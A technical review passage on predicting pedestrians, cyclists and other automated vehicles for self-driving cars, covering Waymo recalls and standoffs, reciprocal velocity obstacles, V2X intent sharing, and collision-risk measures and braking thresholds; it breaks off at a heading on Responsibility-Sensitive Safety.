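Vision-language models might handle unfamiliar streets better than conventional networks, because their training covers far more than traffic. Azarmi and colleagues conclude that these models do generalise better. GPT-4V is an old model, so newer ones may exceed its 72%.

A more basic problem was that GPT-4V gave the correct answer too little probability. With the best prompt, the average log probability it gave the correct answer was −1.52, equivalent to a typical probability of 22%. Always answering 50% would have scored −0.69. Some of the missing probability may have gone to other wordings of the correct answer, but a planner could not use these numbers without adjustment.

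Models must also run quickly, since one that takes half a second to predict a pedestrian's next half second finishes too late to help. *Decoding Pedestrian Crossing Intention from Egocentric Vision via Vision Language Models* (2026) describes studies that avoid this problem by using a large model to label data or train a smaller one. The smaller network can then run in the vehicle, although it may also learn the large model's mistakes.

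### When crossing depends on the car

A pedestrian who wants to cross will often wait to see whether the driver slows, and go only if the driver does. A label that records whether the pedestrian crossed therefore depends on the driver's decision as well as the pedestrian's intention.

Suppose drivers slow down for 30% of the people waiting at a kerb, and 90% of those people cross, compared with 5% of the rest. About 31% cross overall, so a network that forecasts 31% for everyone is calibrated on the recordings. But the forecast is wrong whether or not the ego vehicle slows, because the chance of crossing is 90% if it does and 5% if it doesn't.

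Including the car's speed can make the problem harder to see. The drivers in these recordings could see the pedestrian, and many presumably slowed because they expected the person to cross. The network can therefore infer the driver's prediction from the braking, but an automated vehicle would have no human driver to provide this information. Braking also gives the pedestrian a reason to cross. The gain from 62% to 72% in the tests by Azarmi and colleagues could come from either of these effects, or from a better reading of the pedestrian's movement in the image.

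The network of Landry and Akhloufi also forecasts the car's future speed. If it forecasts that the car will slow, it may predict that the pedestrian will cross, but in an automated vehicle the planner decides whether to slow. The network could instead make one forecast for each candidate speed, and the planner could pick a speed that is safe even if the pedestrian's intention remains unclear. Training a network to make such forecasts properly would require recordings in which cars sometimes slowed for similar pedestrians and sometimes didn't.

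The objection is weaker for the most dangerous cases. Someone who runs after a ball or steps out while looking at a phone is not negotiating, and intends to cross whatever the car does. In the example above, they belong to the 5% who cross even though the car keeps its speed. These cases also have the least data. Only one of the 17 datasets that Fang and colleagues compare considers crashes.

### Hand signals and the Waymo recall

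A police officer directing traffic gives instructions entirely through gestures and barely moves along the road. The officer's track shows a person standing in a junction whether they raise a palm to stop cars or wave them through. A forecast that the officer will stay there can therefore be accurate without helping the ego vehicle decide whether to stop.

On 19 November 2026 Waymo filed a recall with the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), over its vehicles' response to traffic officers' hand signals. According to a Chinese summary of the regulator's notice, 界面新闻's *Waymo在美召回4488辆自动驾驶汽车，因车辆可能无法遵守交警手势停车* (2026), the recall covers 4,488 vehicles with software older than an update of 17 September. These vehicles might stop for an officer's signal but not stay stopped. A vehicle that then entered the junction without permission would be more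 likely to collide. Rivers (2026) notes in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that the recall appears to cover the company's entire fleet.

The recall followed a collision. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that a Waymo vehicle had followed an officer's directions before something temporarily blocked the officer from view. Waymo completed the software update on 6 November, before it filed the recall.

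The vehicles described in the notice had responded to the signal, so the ego vehicle has to remember an officer's instruction as well as recognise a raised hand. A tracker should become less certain of a pedestrian's position the longer a lorry hides them, but an order to stop should stay in force until the officer gives another signal or clearly stops directing traffic. The vehicle must also recognise when the order has ended, or it will block the junction.

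In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan also asks what a vehicle should do if the person waving it through a red light is not a police officer. The same arm movement can be an order, an offer or a greeting, depending on who makes it. A pedestrian at the edge of a crossing who waves the car on otherwise looks ready to cross, so software that considers only position and posture will wrongly infer that they are about to step out.

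### Cyclists

Cyclists have received much less attention. Most of the pedestrian datasets that Fang and colleagues compare have only the labels "crossing" and "not crossing". BLVD is an exception, with eight kinds of intention for riders, but it groups cyclists with motorcyclists. The main scores in the Waymo benchmark are averages across vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists, so a network can improve its score without forecasting cyclists any better.

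A cyclist at 20 km/h moves four times as fast as a pedestrian and covers 17 m in three seconds. An ego vehicle turning across a cycle path therefore has to monitor a much longer stretch of the path than it would of a pavement. Cyclists also overtake cars, often on the side nearest the kerb. If the ego vehicle slows to 10 km/h before turning right and a cyclist is 10 m behind at 20 km/h, they will be level in 3.6 seconds. If the vehicle's forecast has the cyclist staying behind, the vehicle could turn into them.

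The road layout gives early warning that a cyclist will move out to pass an obstacle. For example, a cyclist riding at 20 km/h towards a parked car 15 m ahead will reach it in 2.7 seconds and has to move out before then. An ego vehicle 25 m behind the cyclist, travelling at 50 km/h, will catch up in 3.0 seconds. A prediction that assumes constant velocity keeps the cyclist at the edge of the road, with a gap that looks wide enough for the ego vehicle to pass. The parked car shows that this gap will close, even before the cyclist moves sideways.

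A bicycle also gives a physical cue that a car doesn't. To balance in a turn of radius r at speed v, a cyclist has to lean at an angle θ given by

tan θ = v²/(g·r)

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. For a 10 m radius at 20 km/h, θ is about 17 degrees. Riders normally start to lean by steering briefly the other way, so the first change in heading can point away from the turn. A camera that detects the lean may thus reveal a turn sooner than a track of positions and headings.

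Hand signals can come earlier than any of this, but many riders don't give them. Suppose 20% of cyclists at a junction turn left, 40% of those signal, and 1% of the cyclists not turning left stick out an arm for some other reason. By Bayes' rule, a signal raises the probability of a left turn from 20% to 91%, while the absence of a signal lowers it only to 13%. Cyclists tend to put the hand back on the handlebar before they turn, because they need it to steer and brake. As with the officer's order, the software has to remember a signal that is no longer visible. Unlike with the order, it should give the signal less weight if the cyclist rides past the turning.

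## Other automated vehicles

Another automated vehicle should in some ways be easier to predict than a human driver. It isn't distracted by a phone, and its developers intend it to obey traffic rules. Abdel Madjid and colleagues point out that predictors relying on those rules have fewer possible futures to consider, though human drivers often undo this advantage by breaking the rules. But an automated vehicle and the ego vehicle react to each other at the same time, and they may have no way to settle which goes first.

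### Models trained on people

Most forecasting networks learn from recordings of human traffic, but the same movement can indicate a different intention when software is driving. Suppose that 80% of the cars standing at a side road are waiting to turn and the rest are waiting for a passenger. Human drivers who want to turn take a six-second gap 95% of the time. When a car lets such a gap pass, a network trained on human drivers would lower the probability that it is waiting to turn from 80% to 17%. If the car is automated and would take only half of such gaps when waiting to turn, the correct figure is 67%. A planner that relies on the 17% estimate may not be ready when the car pulls out.

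The ego vehicle could recognise a robotaxi's make from its roof sensors and use a separate model for each fleet, but such a model could go out of date overnight, unlike a model of human drivers, who don't all change their habits on the same day. In KTVU's *Waymo standoff in San Francisco goes viral, company responds*, Billy Riggs of the University of San Francisco notes that engineers can patch the software and then update every vehicle in a fleet immediately.

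Vehicles with the same software also share its errors. Waymo (2024) reported that one of its vehicles hit a pickup truck that was being towed, and that another hit the same pickup a few minutes later. The pickup and the tow truck were pointing in different directions, and the software incorrectly predicted where the pickup would go.

A reaction that helps one automated vehicle avoid a collision can cause problems when nearby vehicles react the same way. Newser's *Waymo Says It's Stopped the Overnight Honking* (2024) reported that Waymo's vehicles were waking residents near a San Francisco car park in August 2024. According to heise online's *Honking in parking lots at night*, the vehicles honk when someone reverses towards them, which set off chain reactions among the parked robotaxis. A Waymo director explained in Engadget's *Waymo director says the company's cars won't honk at each other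 anymore* that the company had intended the feature for avoiding collisions on public roads.

### Velocity obstacles

Two automated vehicles can avoid each other through motion alone if their rules fit together. Unlike the game-theoretic models of human drivers, the best-known rules of this kind need no estimate of what the other vehicle wants. They start from the velocity obstacle, the set of all velocities that would lead the ego vehicle into a collision if the other vehicle held its course and speed. For vehicles A and B that each fit inside a circle, Snape, van den Berg and colleagues, in *The Hybrid Reciprocal Velocity Obstacle*, define it as

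VO = {v : t·(v − v_B) ∈ D(p_B − p_A, r_A + r_B) for some t > 0}

Here p is a vehicle's position, r is the radius of its circle, and v_B is the velocity of B. D(c, r) is a disc with centre c and radius r. On a graph of possible velocities, the set is a cone with its tip at v_B, and A is safe at any velocity outside it.

Suppose two small delivery robots approach each other head-on in an open car park. They are 40 m apart, each travels at 5 m/s, and each fits inside a circle of radius 1 m. Their centres must pass at least 2 m apart, which requires a combined sideways speed of about 0.5 m/s. If each treats the other as a passive obstacle, each steers aside at 0.5 m/s, so their combined sideways speed is twice what they need. Each robot's software then calculates that going straight would be safe, because the other's detour is enough by itself. Both straighten up, which puts them back on a collision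 course, and the cycle repeats.

The reciprocal velocity obstacle, which van den Berg, Lin and Manocha, in *Reciprocal Velocity Obstacles for Real-Time Multi-Agent Navigation*, introduced to stop this oscillation, splits the correction between the two vehicles. Each picks a velocity v′ halfway between its current velocity and one outside the velocity obstacle. The forbidden set becomes

RVO = {v′ : 2v′ − v_A ∈ VO}

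In the car park, each robot now steers aside at 0.25 m/s. Neither robot is allowed to go straight, still, because if one did, the other's 0.25 m/s would be too slow to avoid a collision.

The proof of safety starts with A's rule, which places 2v′_A − v_A − v_B outside a cone with its tip at zero, and B's rule, which places v_A + v_B − 2v′_B outside the same cone. If the vehicles pass on the same side, both points lie beyond the same edge of the cone. The new relative velocity, v′_A − v′_B, is halfway between these points, so it also lies beyond that edge and the vehicles miss each other.

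A later version, optimal reciprocal collision avoidance, calculates the smallest change u in relative velocity that prevents a collision within a set time. Each vehicle then changes its velocity by at least u/2. As *3-D Reciprocal Collision Avoidance on Physical Quadrotor Helicopters with On-Board Sensing* (2014) explains, each neighbour therefore rules out half of all velocities, and the vehicle picks one that no neighbour rules out. *RVC-NMPC* (2025) uses the same idea in a planner for fast drones.

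### What the guarantee depends on

The proof requires both vehicles to pass on the same side. They do so automatically if each picks the permitted velocity closest to its current one, because the smallest correction for one is the opposite of the smallest correction for the other. But a vehicle usually picks the permitted velocity closest to the one it would prefer, and a third vehicle may block the smallest correction. One robot may then steer to its right and the other to its left. They move towards the same side of the car park and their sideways speeds cancel out, as happens when two people meet in a corridor. Snape and colleagues show that this "reciprocal dance" can in extreme cases go on forever. They remedy it by making a robot that tries the wrong side do the whole correction, 0.5 m/s in the example, so that the correct side is easier for both. On an ordinary two-lane road, the rule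 to keep right (or left) already determines the side on which vehicles pass.

The vehicles must also divide the correction consistently. Van den Berg and colleagues allow unequal shares as long as they add up to one. If B ignores the rule and drives straight, A's first correction of 0.25 m/s is only half of what is needed. At each later update, A measures again and makes up half of the remaining shortfall, so with ten updates a second it reaches 97% of the required speed in half a second. This delay is harmless four seconds before a collision. With one second left, the required sideways speed is about 2 m/s, and the same adjustment takes half the remaining time. If each vehicle leaves the whole correction to the other, neither moves aside.

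*Improved Obstacle Avoidance for Autonomous Robots with ORCA-FLC* (2025) notes that the basic method also assumes perfect knowledge of every neighbour's position, size and velocity. *V-RVO* (2021) adds that the guarantee holds only for vehicles that can change velocity directly. A car cannot do this because it cannot slide sideways and takes time to brake. *Geometric Acceleration Obstacles* (2026) cites later variants that use acceleration obstacles, variable shares of responsibility, or limits on how a robot can steer.

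A more basic difficulty for cars is that some corrections cannot be split equally. Suppose two cars are each 20 m from a conflict point, approaching at right angles at 10 m/s, and their centres must stay 3 m apart. If they change only their speeds, the reciprocal solution is for one to slow by about 1.1 m/s and the other to speed up by the same amount. If both slow by 1.1 m/s, they still arrive together, a quarter of a second later. The geometry here doesn't favour either car, so the cars need some other basis for choosing which goes first.

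### When both vehicles wait

When automated vehicles meet on a street with room for only one car, they can't pass if each gives way only partly. In October 2026 a Waymo, a Zoox (Amazon's robotaxi) and a Tesla Cybercab met on a narrow street in Austin, Texas, with parked cars on both sides. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *无人驾驶名场面！CyberCab、Zoox、Waymo三车堵在一条路上 谁也不让谁* (2026), the person filming said that the Waymo kept inching forward. The Cybercab backed up to make room, but repeated moves back and forth did not clear the street. The article attributes the deadlock to the lack of any communication between the companies' vehicles. The footage alone can't establish this, since backing up is a clear signal and the Waymo's software may have misread it. In *First Robotaxi Triell*, Herger (2026) argues more broadly that robotaxis trained to handle erratic human drivers now meet other robotaxis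 that are erratic in a different way.

Alvarez (2026) reported in *Wrong-lane Waymo leaves Tesla Cybercab sandwiched between two Waymos in Austin* that about a week later, also in Austin, a Waymo turned right into the wrong lane and left a Cybercab stuck between two Waymos.

Automated vehicles can hit or obstruct each other even when they run the same software. On 6 December 2025, two Waymos touched at low speed during a multi-point turn on a dead-end street in San Francisco. A third, coming the other way, appeared to have stopped when it sensed them, according to ABC30's *3 Waymo self-driving cars in 'standoff' cause traffic jam in San Francisco* (2025). Identical rules can also cause a traffic jam when every vehicle makes the same cautious choice. *Double Parked Box Truck Confuses 20+ Waymos* (Herger, 2026) describes a van that had apparently stopped in its lane and 23 Waymos lined up behind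 it because none would cross the double solid line to pass.

These videos show that standoffs happen, but not how often, because nobody posts a video of two robotaxis passing smoothly.

*STCLocker* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) searched systematically for deadlocks in simulations where several vehicles ran the same driving software. In one example, a car going straight and a car turning left each stop for the other. To detect such cases, the program draws an arrow from each stationary vehicle to any vehicle whose forecast path conflicts with its own, and reports a deadlock when the arrows form a loop. It then varies routes and starting times to create more conflicts. The search found about 188 deadlocks, compared with 59 for the best existing method. Because the search deliberately creates conflicts, these counts don't measure how common deadlocks are in traffic. They show that both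 driving systems tested can deadlock, including one that supports communication between vehicles.

Random delays could break many of these ties. If two stationary cars each wait a random time of up to three seconds before moving, and each needs half a second to notice that the other has started, they will clash 31% of the time. The chance that they clash three times in a row is 3%. Random delays work at a junction, where either car can go first, but not on the Austin street, where one car had to reverse and the others had to let it.

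### Status messages and declared plans

Automated vehicles can also communicate their intentions more directly, by radio. *CoSafe* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) summarises a standard from SAE, an engineering body, that distinguishes four classes of cooperation. Vehicles can share their status, share their intentions, seek an agreement, or follow instructions from an authorised body such as a roadside unit.

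Status messages are the simplest kind that vehicles send each other. They carry a vehicle's position and speed, and can include its steering angle, acceleration and braking. The receiver still has to forecast what the sender will do, but it has better data and can forecast even when a building blocks the view.

Selvaraj, Vitale and colleagues (2024), in *Edge-assisted ML-aided Uncertainty-aware Vehicle Collision Avoidance at Urban Intersections*, tested how far status messages can go. They placed the forecasting software on a computer at the edge of the mobile network, close to the junction. It works as follows:

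1. Vehicles send status messages, and roadside sensors add information such as the traffic-light phase.
2. One neural network uses the last three seconds of each track to forecast the next three. Another estimates a range that should contain 80% of future positions.
3. A classifier made of many decision trees checks each pair of vehicles for a likely collision.
4. If it predicts a collision three times in a row, over 0.3 seconds, the computer tells both vehicles to brake.

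The tests used simulated traffic at junctions without traffic control in Luxembourg and Monaco. After three seconds, the average forecast error was 1.1 m in Luxembourg and 0.8 m in Monaco, compared with about 7 m for a constant-speed Kalman filter. The software detected all 90 collisions in the test data, nearly all at least two seconds ahead. The estimated range helped because a wide range can justify an alarm even when the central forecasts stay apart. A simpler rule that used only the forecast distance missed two collisions and sometimes gave as little as 1.2 seconds of warning.

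There were also 64 false alarms. In 43 of these, the vehicles came within 5 m of each other. However, the Luxembourg simulation had 197 collisions in five hours, far more than any real junction would. Its 30 false alarms came from a fifth of that traffic, about an hour's worth, so a similar real junction might have about 30 false alarms an hour and almost no true alarms.

Radio transmission caused little of the delay. Selvaraj and colleagues allowed at most 18 milliseconds for transmission, 23 for computing and 400 for processing in the vehicle, plus an average of 680 for a human driver to react. Automated vehicles avoided every collision when they braked at 9 m/s². Human drivers had one collision at each junction, though the one in Luxembourg happened only with braking gentler than 9 m/s². Both collisions followed a driver's sudden hard braking, which no earlier status message could have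 revealed.

### Lane changes with shared plans

A vehicle that shares its intentions broadcasts its planned trajectory, so others don't have to infer it. Molina-Masegosa, Avedisov and colleagues (2025), in *Importance of Intent-Sharing for V2X-based Maneuver Coordination*, measured the benefit in simulation. They explain that SAE's 2023 standard for manoeuvre messages makes the planned trajectory optional. The European standards body ETSI is still discussing its own manoeuvre message, but already lets vehicles add a future trajectory to status messages about once a second.

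The simulated motorway was 5 km long, with three lanes in each direction and one lorry for every four cars. When the ego vehicle planned to change lanes within five seconds but another vehicle was in the way, it first checked that the change would work if that vehicle braked at 2 m/s² for one second and then held its speed. It then sent requests for help every 0.1 seconds for up to one second. If the other vehicle accepted, the ego vehicle attempted the change, abandoning it if it took three seconds longer than planned.

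One version of the ego vehicle predicted its neighbours' motion by assuming constant speed. The other used the plans of vehicles up to 500 m ahead and immediately behind. The table shows how many of the agreed lane changes succeeded, and how many failed per vehicle per hour.

| Road | Vehicles per km of lane | Succeeded, constant speed | Succeeded, shared plans | Failures per hour, constant speed | Failures per hour, shared plans |
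|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 15 | 57.3% | 85.2% | 3.1 | 0.7 |
| Clear | 25 | 41.0% | 79.1% | 5.2 | 1.6 |
| Stationary vehicle in right lane | 15 | 55.3% | 84.6% | 3.6 | 1.0 |
| Stationary vehicle in right lane | 25 | 47.3% | 78.9% | 5.0 | 1.6 |

The 41.0% looks like an error, because the study also reports 5.1 successes and 5.2 failures per vehicle per hour for that case, which gives a rate of about 50%. The improvement is still large, and most of it comes from avoiding requests that would have failed. On the clear road with lighter traffic, successful lane changes rose only from 4.1 to 4.4 per vehicle per hour.

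These figures are close to the best that shared plans could achieve. The simulator calculated the "shared" trajectories with the same equations that moved the vehicles, so they were accurate except for the effects of traffic beyond 500 m. Constant speed is also a weak baseline. In the highD tests of Asamoah and colleagues, a neural network's error after four seconds was less than a third of the constant-velocity error, so shared plans would probably improve less on a good forecaster. The study counted abandoned lane changes as failed coordination and did not measure collisions.

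### Missing, outdated and false messages

Radio helps only when both vehicles have it. If 10% of vehicles are equipped and they mix randomly with the rest, both vehicles can communicate in 1% of encounters. Pedestrians and cyclists usually send no signal, so the ego vehicle needs its own forecasts in any case.

Messages also go out of date. Suppose a car broadcasts a plan to hold 25 m/s and then brakes at 8 m/s². A receiver that still relies on that plan one second after the braking starts will place the car 4 m too far ahead and overestimate its speed by 8 m/s. Molina-Masegosa and colleagues reduce this risk by having vehicles send a new plan whenever the old one changes significantly, and at least once a second otherwise, but this only helps if the new message arrives.

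Molina-Masegosa and colleagues expect shared plans to improve every vehicle's forecasts, which in turn improve the next plans. But if two cars both broadcast plans to go, each may respond with a plan to wait, and then both may switch back. Velocity obstacle methods can produce the same oscillation. A request that needs the other vehicle's acceptance avoids this problem, because the accepted plan is a commitment. CoSafe instead uses a roadside unit, which collects plans from the automated vehicles, checks them for collisions and deadlocks over the next three seconds, and sends new trajectories only to the vehicles it classifies as unsafe. In simulations with seven driving systems, this reduced safety violations by an average of 88%.

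A declared plan can also be false, because of a fault or on purpose. A digital signature can prove who sent a message but not that the sender will do what it says. The ego vehicle can check the plan against what its own sensors measure, using the same comparison as a Kalman filter:

d² = (z − ẑ)ᵀ·S⁻¹·(z − ẑ)

Here z is the measured position and speed, ẑ is the plan's prediction for this moment, and S is the uncertainty in their difference. If d² is larger than noise alone could produce, the software should discard the plan and return to its own forecast.

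An automated vehicle's declared intention is most useful before the vehicle begins the movement, when the ego vehicle cannot yet check it. For example, a car travelling at 10 m/s, 20 m from a give-way line, must slow at 2.5 m/s² if it has announced that it will brake steadily and stop at the line. If it doesn't slow at all and the ego vehicle measures speed with a standard deviation of 0.2 m/s, the difference from the expected speed reaches three standard deviations after 0.24 seconds, when the car is still 17.6 m from the line. If the car instead announces that it will hold its speed for one second and then brake harder, the ego vehicle cannot tell from its motion during that second whether it will brake.

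CoSafe makes only part of this comparison. It uses position and heading to match each message to a vehicle that the sensors have detected, then accepts the reported speed and plan. It would therefore accept a false plan from a vehicle that reports its true position.

Until a car's motion confirms its announced plan, the ego vehicle can rely on that plan more or less depending on how harmful an error would be. If a car announces that it will pull out, slowing down is reasonable even without other evidence, although someone could send false announcements to hold up traffic. If a car announces that it will wait, the ego vehicle should stay able to stop until that car slows down.

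## Turning forecasts into a measure of collision danger

Once the ego vehicle has a forecast, its planner must decide whether the danger justifies braking. The simplest measures of danger use only positions and speeds. Others also use the probabilities in the forecast. Worst-case rules ignore probabilities and keep the ego vehicle far enough from other road users to avoid a collision whatever they might reasonably do.

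### Measures based on speed and distance

When one vehicle closes on another in the same lane, the time to collision is the gap d divided by the closing speed Δv. Hayward introduced it in 1972, and it is still the most widely used measure, according to *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (2026).

Required deceleration is the gentlest constant braking that would prevent the collision. If the vehicle ahead keeps its speed, it is

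Δv²/(2d)

Time to react is the time left before a collision becomes unavoidable. The software calculates the last moment at which each evasive manoeuvre would still succeed and takes the latest of these. If T is the time to collision and Δv is the closing speed, braking with deceleration a must start by T − Δv/(2a). Moving a distance w sideways with sideways acceleration s must start by T − √(2w/s).

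In the table, the ego vehicle is two seconds from a stationary obstacle. It can brake at 8 m/s² or move 2 m sideways at 5 m/s².

| Speed | Gap | Required deceleration | Time left to brake | Time left to steer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s (18 km/h) | 10 m | 1.25 m/s² | 1.7 s | 1.1 s |
| 20 m/s (72 km/h) | 40 m | 5 m/s² | 0.75 s | 1.1 s |
| 36 m/s (130 km/h) | 72 m | 9 m/s² | too late | 1.1 s |

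The time to collision is the same in every row, although the first case needs only gentle braking and the last needs more deceleration than the brakes can provide. Required deceleration shows this difference but ignores steering, which in this example can still avoid a collision when it is too late to brake at speeds above about 51 km/h. Time to react includes steering, but it overestimates the time left if there is no free space beside the obstacle.

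For crossing paths, a common measure is the difference between the two arrival times at the conflict point. If the ego vehicle is 40 m away and another car is 30 m away, both at 10 m/s, they arrive one second apart. This measure doesn't include how much time remains before they arrive. Two cars that are both 100 m from the junction at 14 m/s have a difference of zero, even though they have about seven seconds to slow down. *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* (2021) describes a version that multiplies the difference by the sum of the two arrival times so that distant encounters look less dangerous, but the result is still zero when both cars would arrive at the same time.

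Software usually calculates all these measures as if everyone will carry on as they are. *Counterfactual Closing-Acceleration Risk* (Laughter, 2026) found that the following car was no faster than its leader in 51% of 745,540 frames of car-following on a Chinese expressway. The time to collision is then infinite and the required deceleration zero, even if the follower is accelerating towards a car that is about to brake. Laughter calculated that the cars would collide in 7.6% of these supposedly safe frames if the leader braked at 6 m/s² and the follower kept its current acceleration for one second before braking equally hard.

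Time to collision can also be lowest just as the danger ends. *Driving risk emerges from the required two-dimensional joint evasive acceleration* (Cheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a merge in which one driver slowed to let the other in. Two versions of time to collision fell to 1.37 and 1.64 seconds, then jumped to infinity once the cars were no longer on a collision course. At the lowest point, a change in relative acceleration of only 0.07 m/s² would have kept the cars apart.

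Cheng and colleagues propose this smallest sufficient acceleration as the measure of danger. If r(τ) is the predicted position of one road user relative to the other after τ seconds, and C is the set of relative positions in which they overlap, the measure is

min |a| such that r(τ) + ½·a·τ² stays outside C

where a can point in any direction, so the measure covers braking and steering together. The researchers compared 658 reconstructed crashes with about 44,000 recorded conflicts that ended safely. Given a moment from the last 1.5 seconds before a crash and the most dangerous moment of a harmless conflict, the measure ranked the crash higher 93% of the time. The best older measure did so 87% of the time. Some of this separation may reflect differences between reconstructed and recorded trajectories, but that would affect the older measures too.

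None of these numbers is a probability. *Simulating the Unseen* (2025) points out that there is no agreed threshold below which a time to collision is dangerous, and that many encounters below 1.5 seconds end safely. *Comparison-Based Ordinal Learning for Proactive Driving Risk Assessment* (2026) attributes the problem to building such measures from assumptions about motion rather than from the outcomes of real encounters. In *Learning collision risk proactively from naturalistic driving data at scale* (2026), Jiao, Calvert and colleagues instead learn a measure from everyday driving. It gave earlier and more accurate warnings than existing measures in rear-end, merging and crossing conflicts. It depended strongly on the road surface and on how the vehicles had moved in the past second.

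### Adding up the risk over manoeuvres

A forecast with several modes makes it possible to calculate a probability of collision. For each manoeuvre m that another road user might make, the software multiplies the probability of the manoeuvre by the probability of a collision if it happens, then adds up the results:

P(collision) = Σ P(m)·P(collision | m)

Suppose a car in the next lane has a 20% chance of cutting in. If it does and the ego vehicle carries on, there is a 60% chance of a collision. If it stays in its lane, the chance is 0.1%. The total is

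0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.001 = 0.1208

or about 12%. Nearly all of this comes from the cut-in, so the result depends heavily on how well the software has inferred the driver's intention. If the true chance of a cut-in is 5%, the risk is only 3%. A planner that considered only the most likely manoeuvre would put the risk at 0.1%, which is 120 times too low.

Some systems keep only the most likely manoeuvre. *Visual Area of Interests based Multimodal Trajectory Prediction for Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2022) describes one that warns a human driver about pedestrians at junctions. It predicts the driver's turns, partly from where the driver is looking. In a simulated drive with 21 turns, 16 of which led to a collision, it detected all 16 with no false alarms. A system that added up the risk over manoeuvres also detected all 16, with one false alarm. But the second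 system had no gaze data, so the test does not show that ignoring the less likely manoeuvres is harmless.

### Sampling positions and checking for overlap

The 60% and the 0.1% have to come from the trajectories themselves. Two vehicles collide if their outlines overlap at the same moment, and the usual way to estimate how likely this is resembles repeated rolls of a die:

1. For one manoeuvre, the software takes the forecast position at a future moment, together with its uncertainty.
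2. It draws many random positions from that distribution.
3. At each position, it places a rectangle the size of the vehicle and checks whether the rectangle overlaps the ego vehicle's planned position at that moment.
4. The share of rectangles that overlap is the estimated probability of a collision at that moment.

Zhang and colleagues repeat this for each moment in the forecast and use the highest result. This can understate the risk. For example, with a 10% chance of overlap at each of three moments, the overall chance is 10% if the same possible futures collide each time, but 30% if different ones do. Sampling whole trajectories and counting those that overlap at any moment avoids the problem.

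The time between checks also matters. Zhang and colleagues check every 0.3 seconds. A car at 20 m/s moves 6 m in that time, so the software could miss a glancing collision between two cars crossing at that speed. The problem is smaller at about 10 m/s, the speed of their test drivers.

Estimating a small collision probability takes many samples. With 100 samples, an estimate of 60% has a standard error of about five percentage points, which is good enough for most decisions. But if the true probability is 0.1%, 100 samples will contain no collision nine times out of ten. Estimating that probability with a standard error of a tenth of its value takes about 100,000 samples. Sampling each manoeuvre separately helps, because even an unlikely cut-in then gets its own set of samples.

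*A survey on motion prediction and risk assessment for intelligent vehicles* also describes dividing the road into cells and adding up the probabilities that both vehicles are in the same cell. Unlike sampling, this avoids random error, but large cells make it hard to distinguish a collision from a near miss.

### Why most alarms are false

False alarms are an even bigger problem here than in predicting lane changes or crossings, because dangerous encounters are much rarer. Suppose one encounter in 10,000 is dangerous, and a detector flags 99% of dangerous encounters and 1% of harmless ones. In a million encounters, it flags 99 of the 100 dangerous ones and 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones, so only about one alarm in 100 is correct. Flagging all 100 dangerous encounters would hardly change this. For half of the alarms to be correct, the detector could flag only about one harmless encounter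 in 10,000.

A common way to reduce false alarms is to require several detections in a row, as Selvaraj and colleagues do. The improvement is much smaller than it would be if detections were independent, because successive detections, like successive readings of a car's sideways speed, are strongly correlated. With independent detections, requiring three in a row would cut false alarms from one in 100 harmless encounters to one in a million, and 97 of every 98 alarms would be correct. Waiting for repeated detections also uses up time in which the vehicle could brake.

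The same arithmetic applies to the thresholds that Cheng and colleagues tested. Only 0.5% of the values from everyday traffic exceeded the strictest threshold, and at that threshold their measure gave warnings more than twice as early as those based on time to collision. If one encounter in 10,000 were dangerous, and a warning system flagged every dangerous encounter but also 0.5% of harmless ones, only about one warning in 50 would be correct.

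It is also hard to show that a detector is good enough. Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) report in *REACT* that their collision-avoidance system had no false alarms and no missed dangers in four types of high-risk scenario. To show with 95% confidence that a system wrongly flags fewer than one in 10,000 harmless encounters, testers would have to run it through about 30,000 of them without a false alarm.

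### When the risk justifies braking

A detector that is usually wrong can still be useful, because a needless stop costs far less than a crash. Let p be the probability of a collision if the ego vehicle carries on, L the cost of the collision and B the cost of braking needlessly. Suppose for now that braking always prevents the collision. Carrying on has an expected cost of p·L, and braking has an expected cost of (1 − p)·B. Braking is better when

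p > B/(B + L)

If a collision is 1,000 times as bad as a needless stop, the threshold for stopping is a collision probability of about 0.1%. The 12% risk from the possible cut-in is far higher, and so is the 1% chance that an alarm from the detector described earlier is correct.

Any threshold therefore implies a judgement about how bad a needless intervention is compared with a collision, even if nobody made that judgement deliberately. Zhang and colleagues set theirs at 40% without discussing this comparison. If the vehicle had no later chance to brake, that threshold would imply that a needless intervention is two-thirds as bad as hitting a pedestrian. A high threshold makes more sense if the vehicle can wait for better information and still brake in time.

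If braking prevents only a fraction e of collisions, the threshold becomes B/(B + e·L). When e is 50%, the threshold roughly doubles, to 0.2%. B depends on how hard the vehicle brakes, so slowing gently is reasonable at a much lower collision probability than an emergency stop is.

L depends mainly on the speed of the impact. *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* gives a formula for the probability that a collision between two vehicles is fatal:

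P(fatal) ≈ (Δv / 31.74 m/s)⁴

Here Δv is the change in a vehicle's speed during the collision, not the closing speed. The probability of death is about 1% when Δv is 10 m/s and 16% when it is 20 m/s. If L is proportional to this probability, doubling Δv lowers the braking threshold by a factor of almost 16.

At thresholds this low, an error in p of a fraction of a percentage point can decide whether the vehicle brakes.

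### Reachable sets

One way to avoid depending on small probabilities is to plan for everything that could physically happen. A reachable set contains every position a road user could occupy at a given moment, given limits on how hard they can accelerate, brake and turn. A car travelling at 15 m/s that can brake at 8 m/s² and accelerate at 3 m/s² will be between 11 and 16.5 m further on after one second, and between 14 and 58.5 m after three. If the ego vehicle stays out of this set at every moment, it cannot collide with the car, whatever the driver intends.

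Reachable sets, however, soon cover most of the road. On a two-lane road, an oncoming car might need to move only 1.5 m sideways to hit the ego vehicle, which takes 0.8 seconds at a lateral acceleration of 5 m/s². A planner required to stay out of the full reachable set would therefore never pass an oncoming car. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) similarly argue in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* that a car with traffic on every side can do nothing to guarantee that no other car will hit it. They add that it could avoid such positions only by staying in the car park.

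### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

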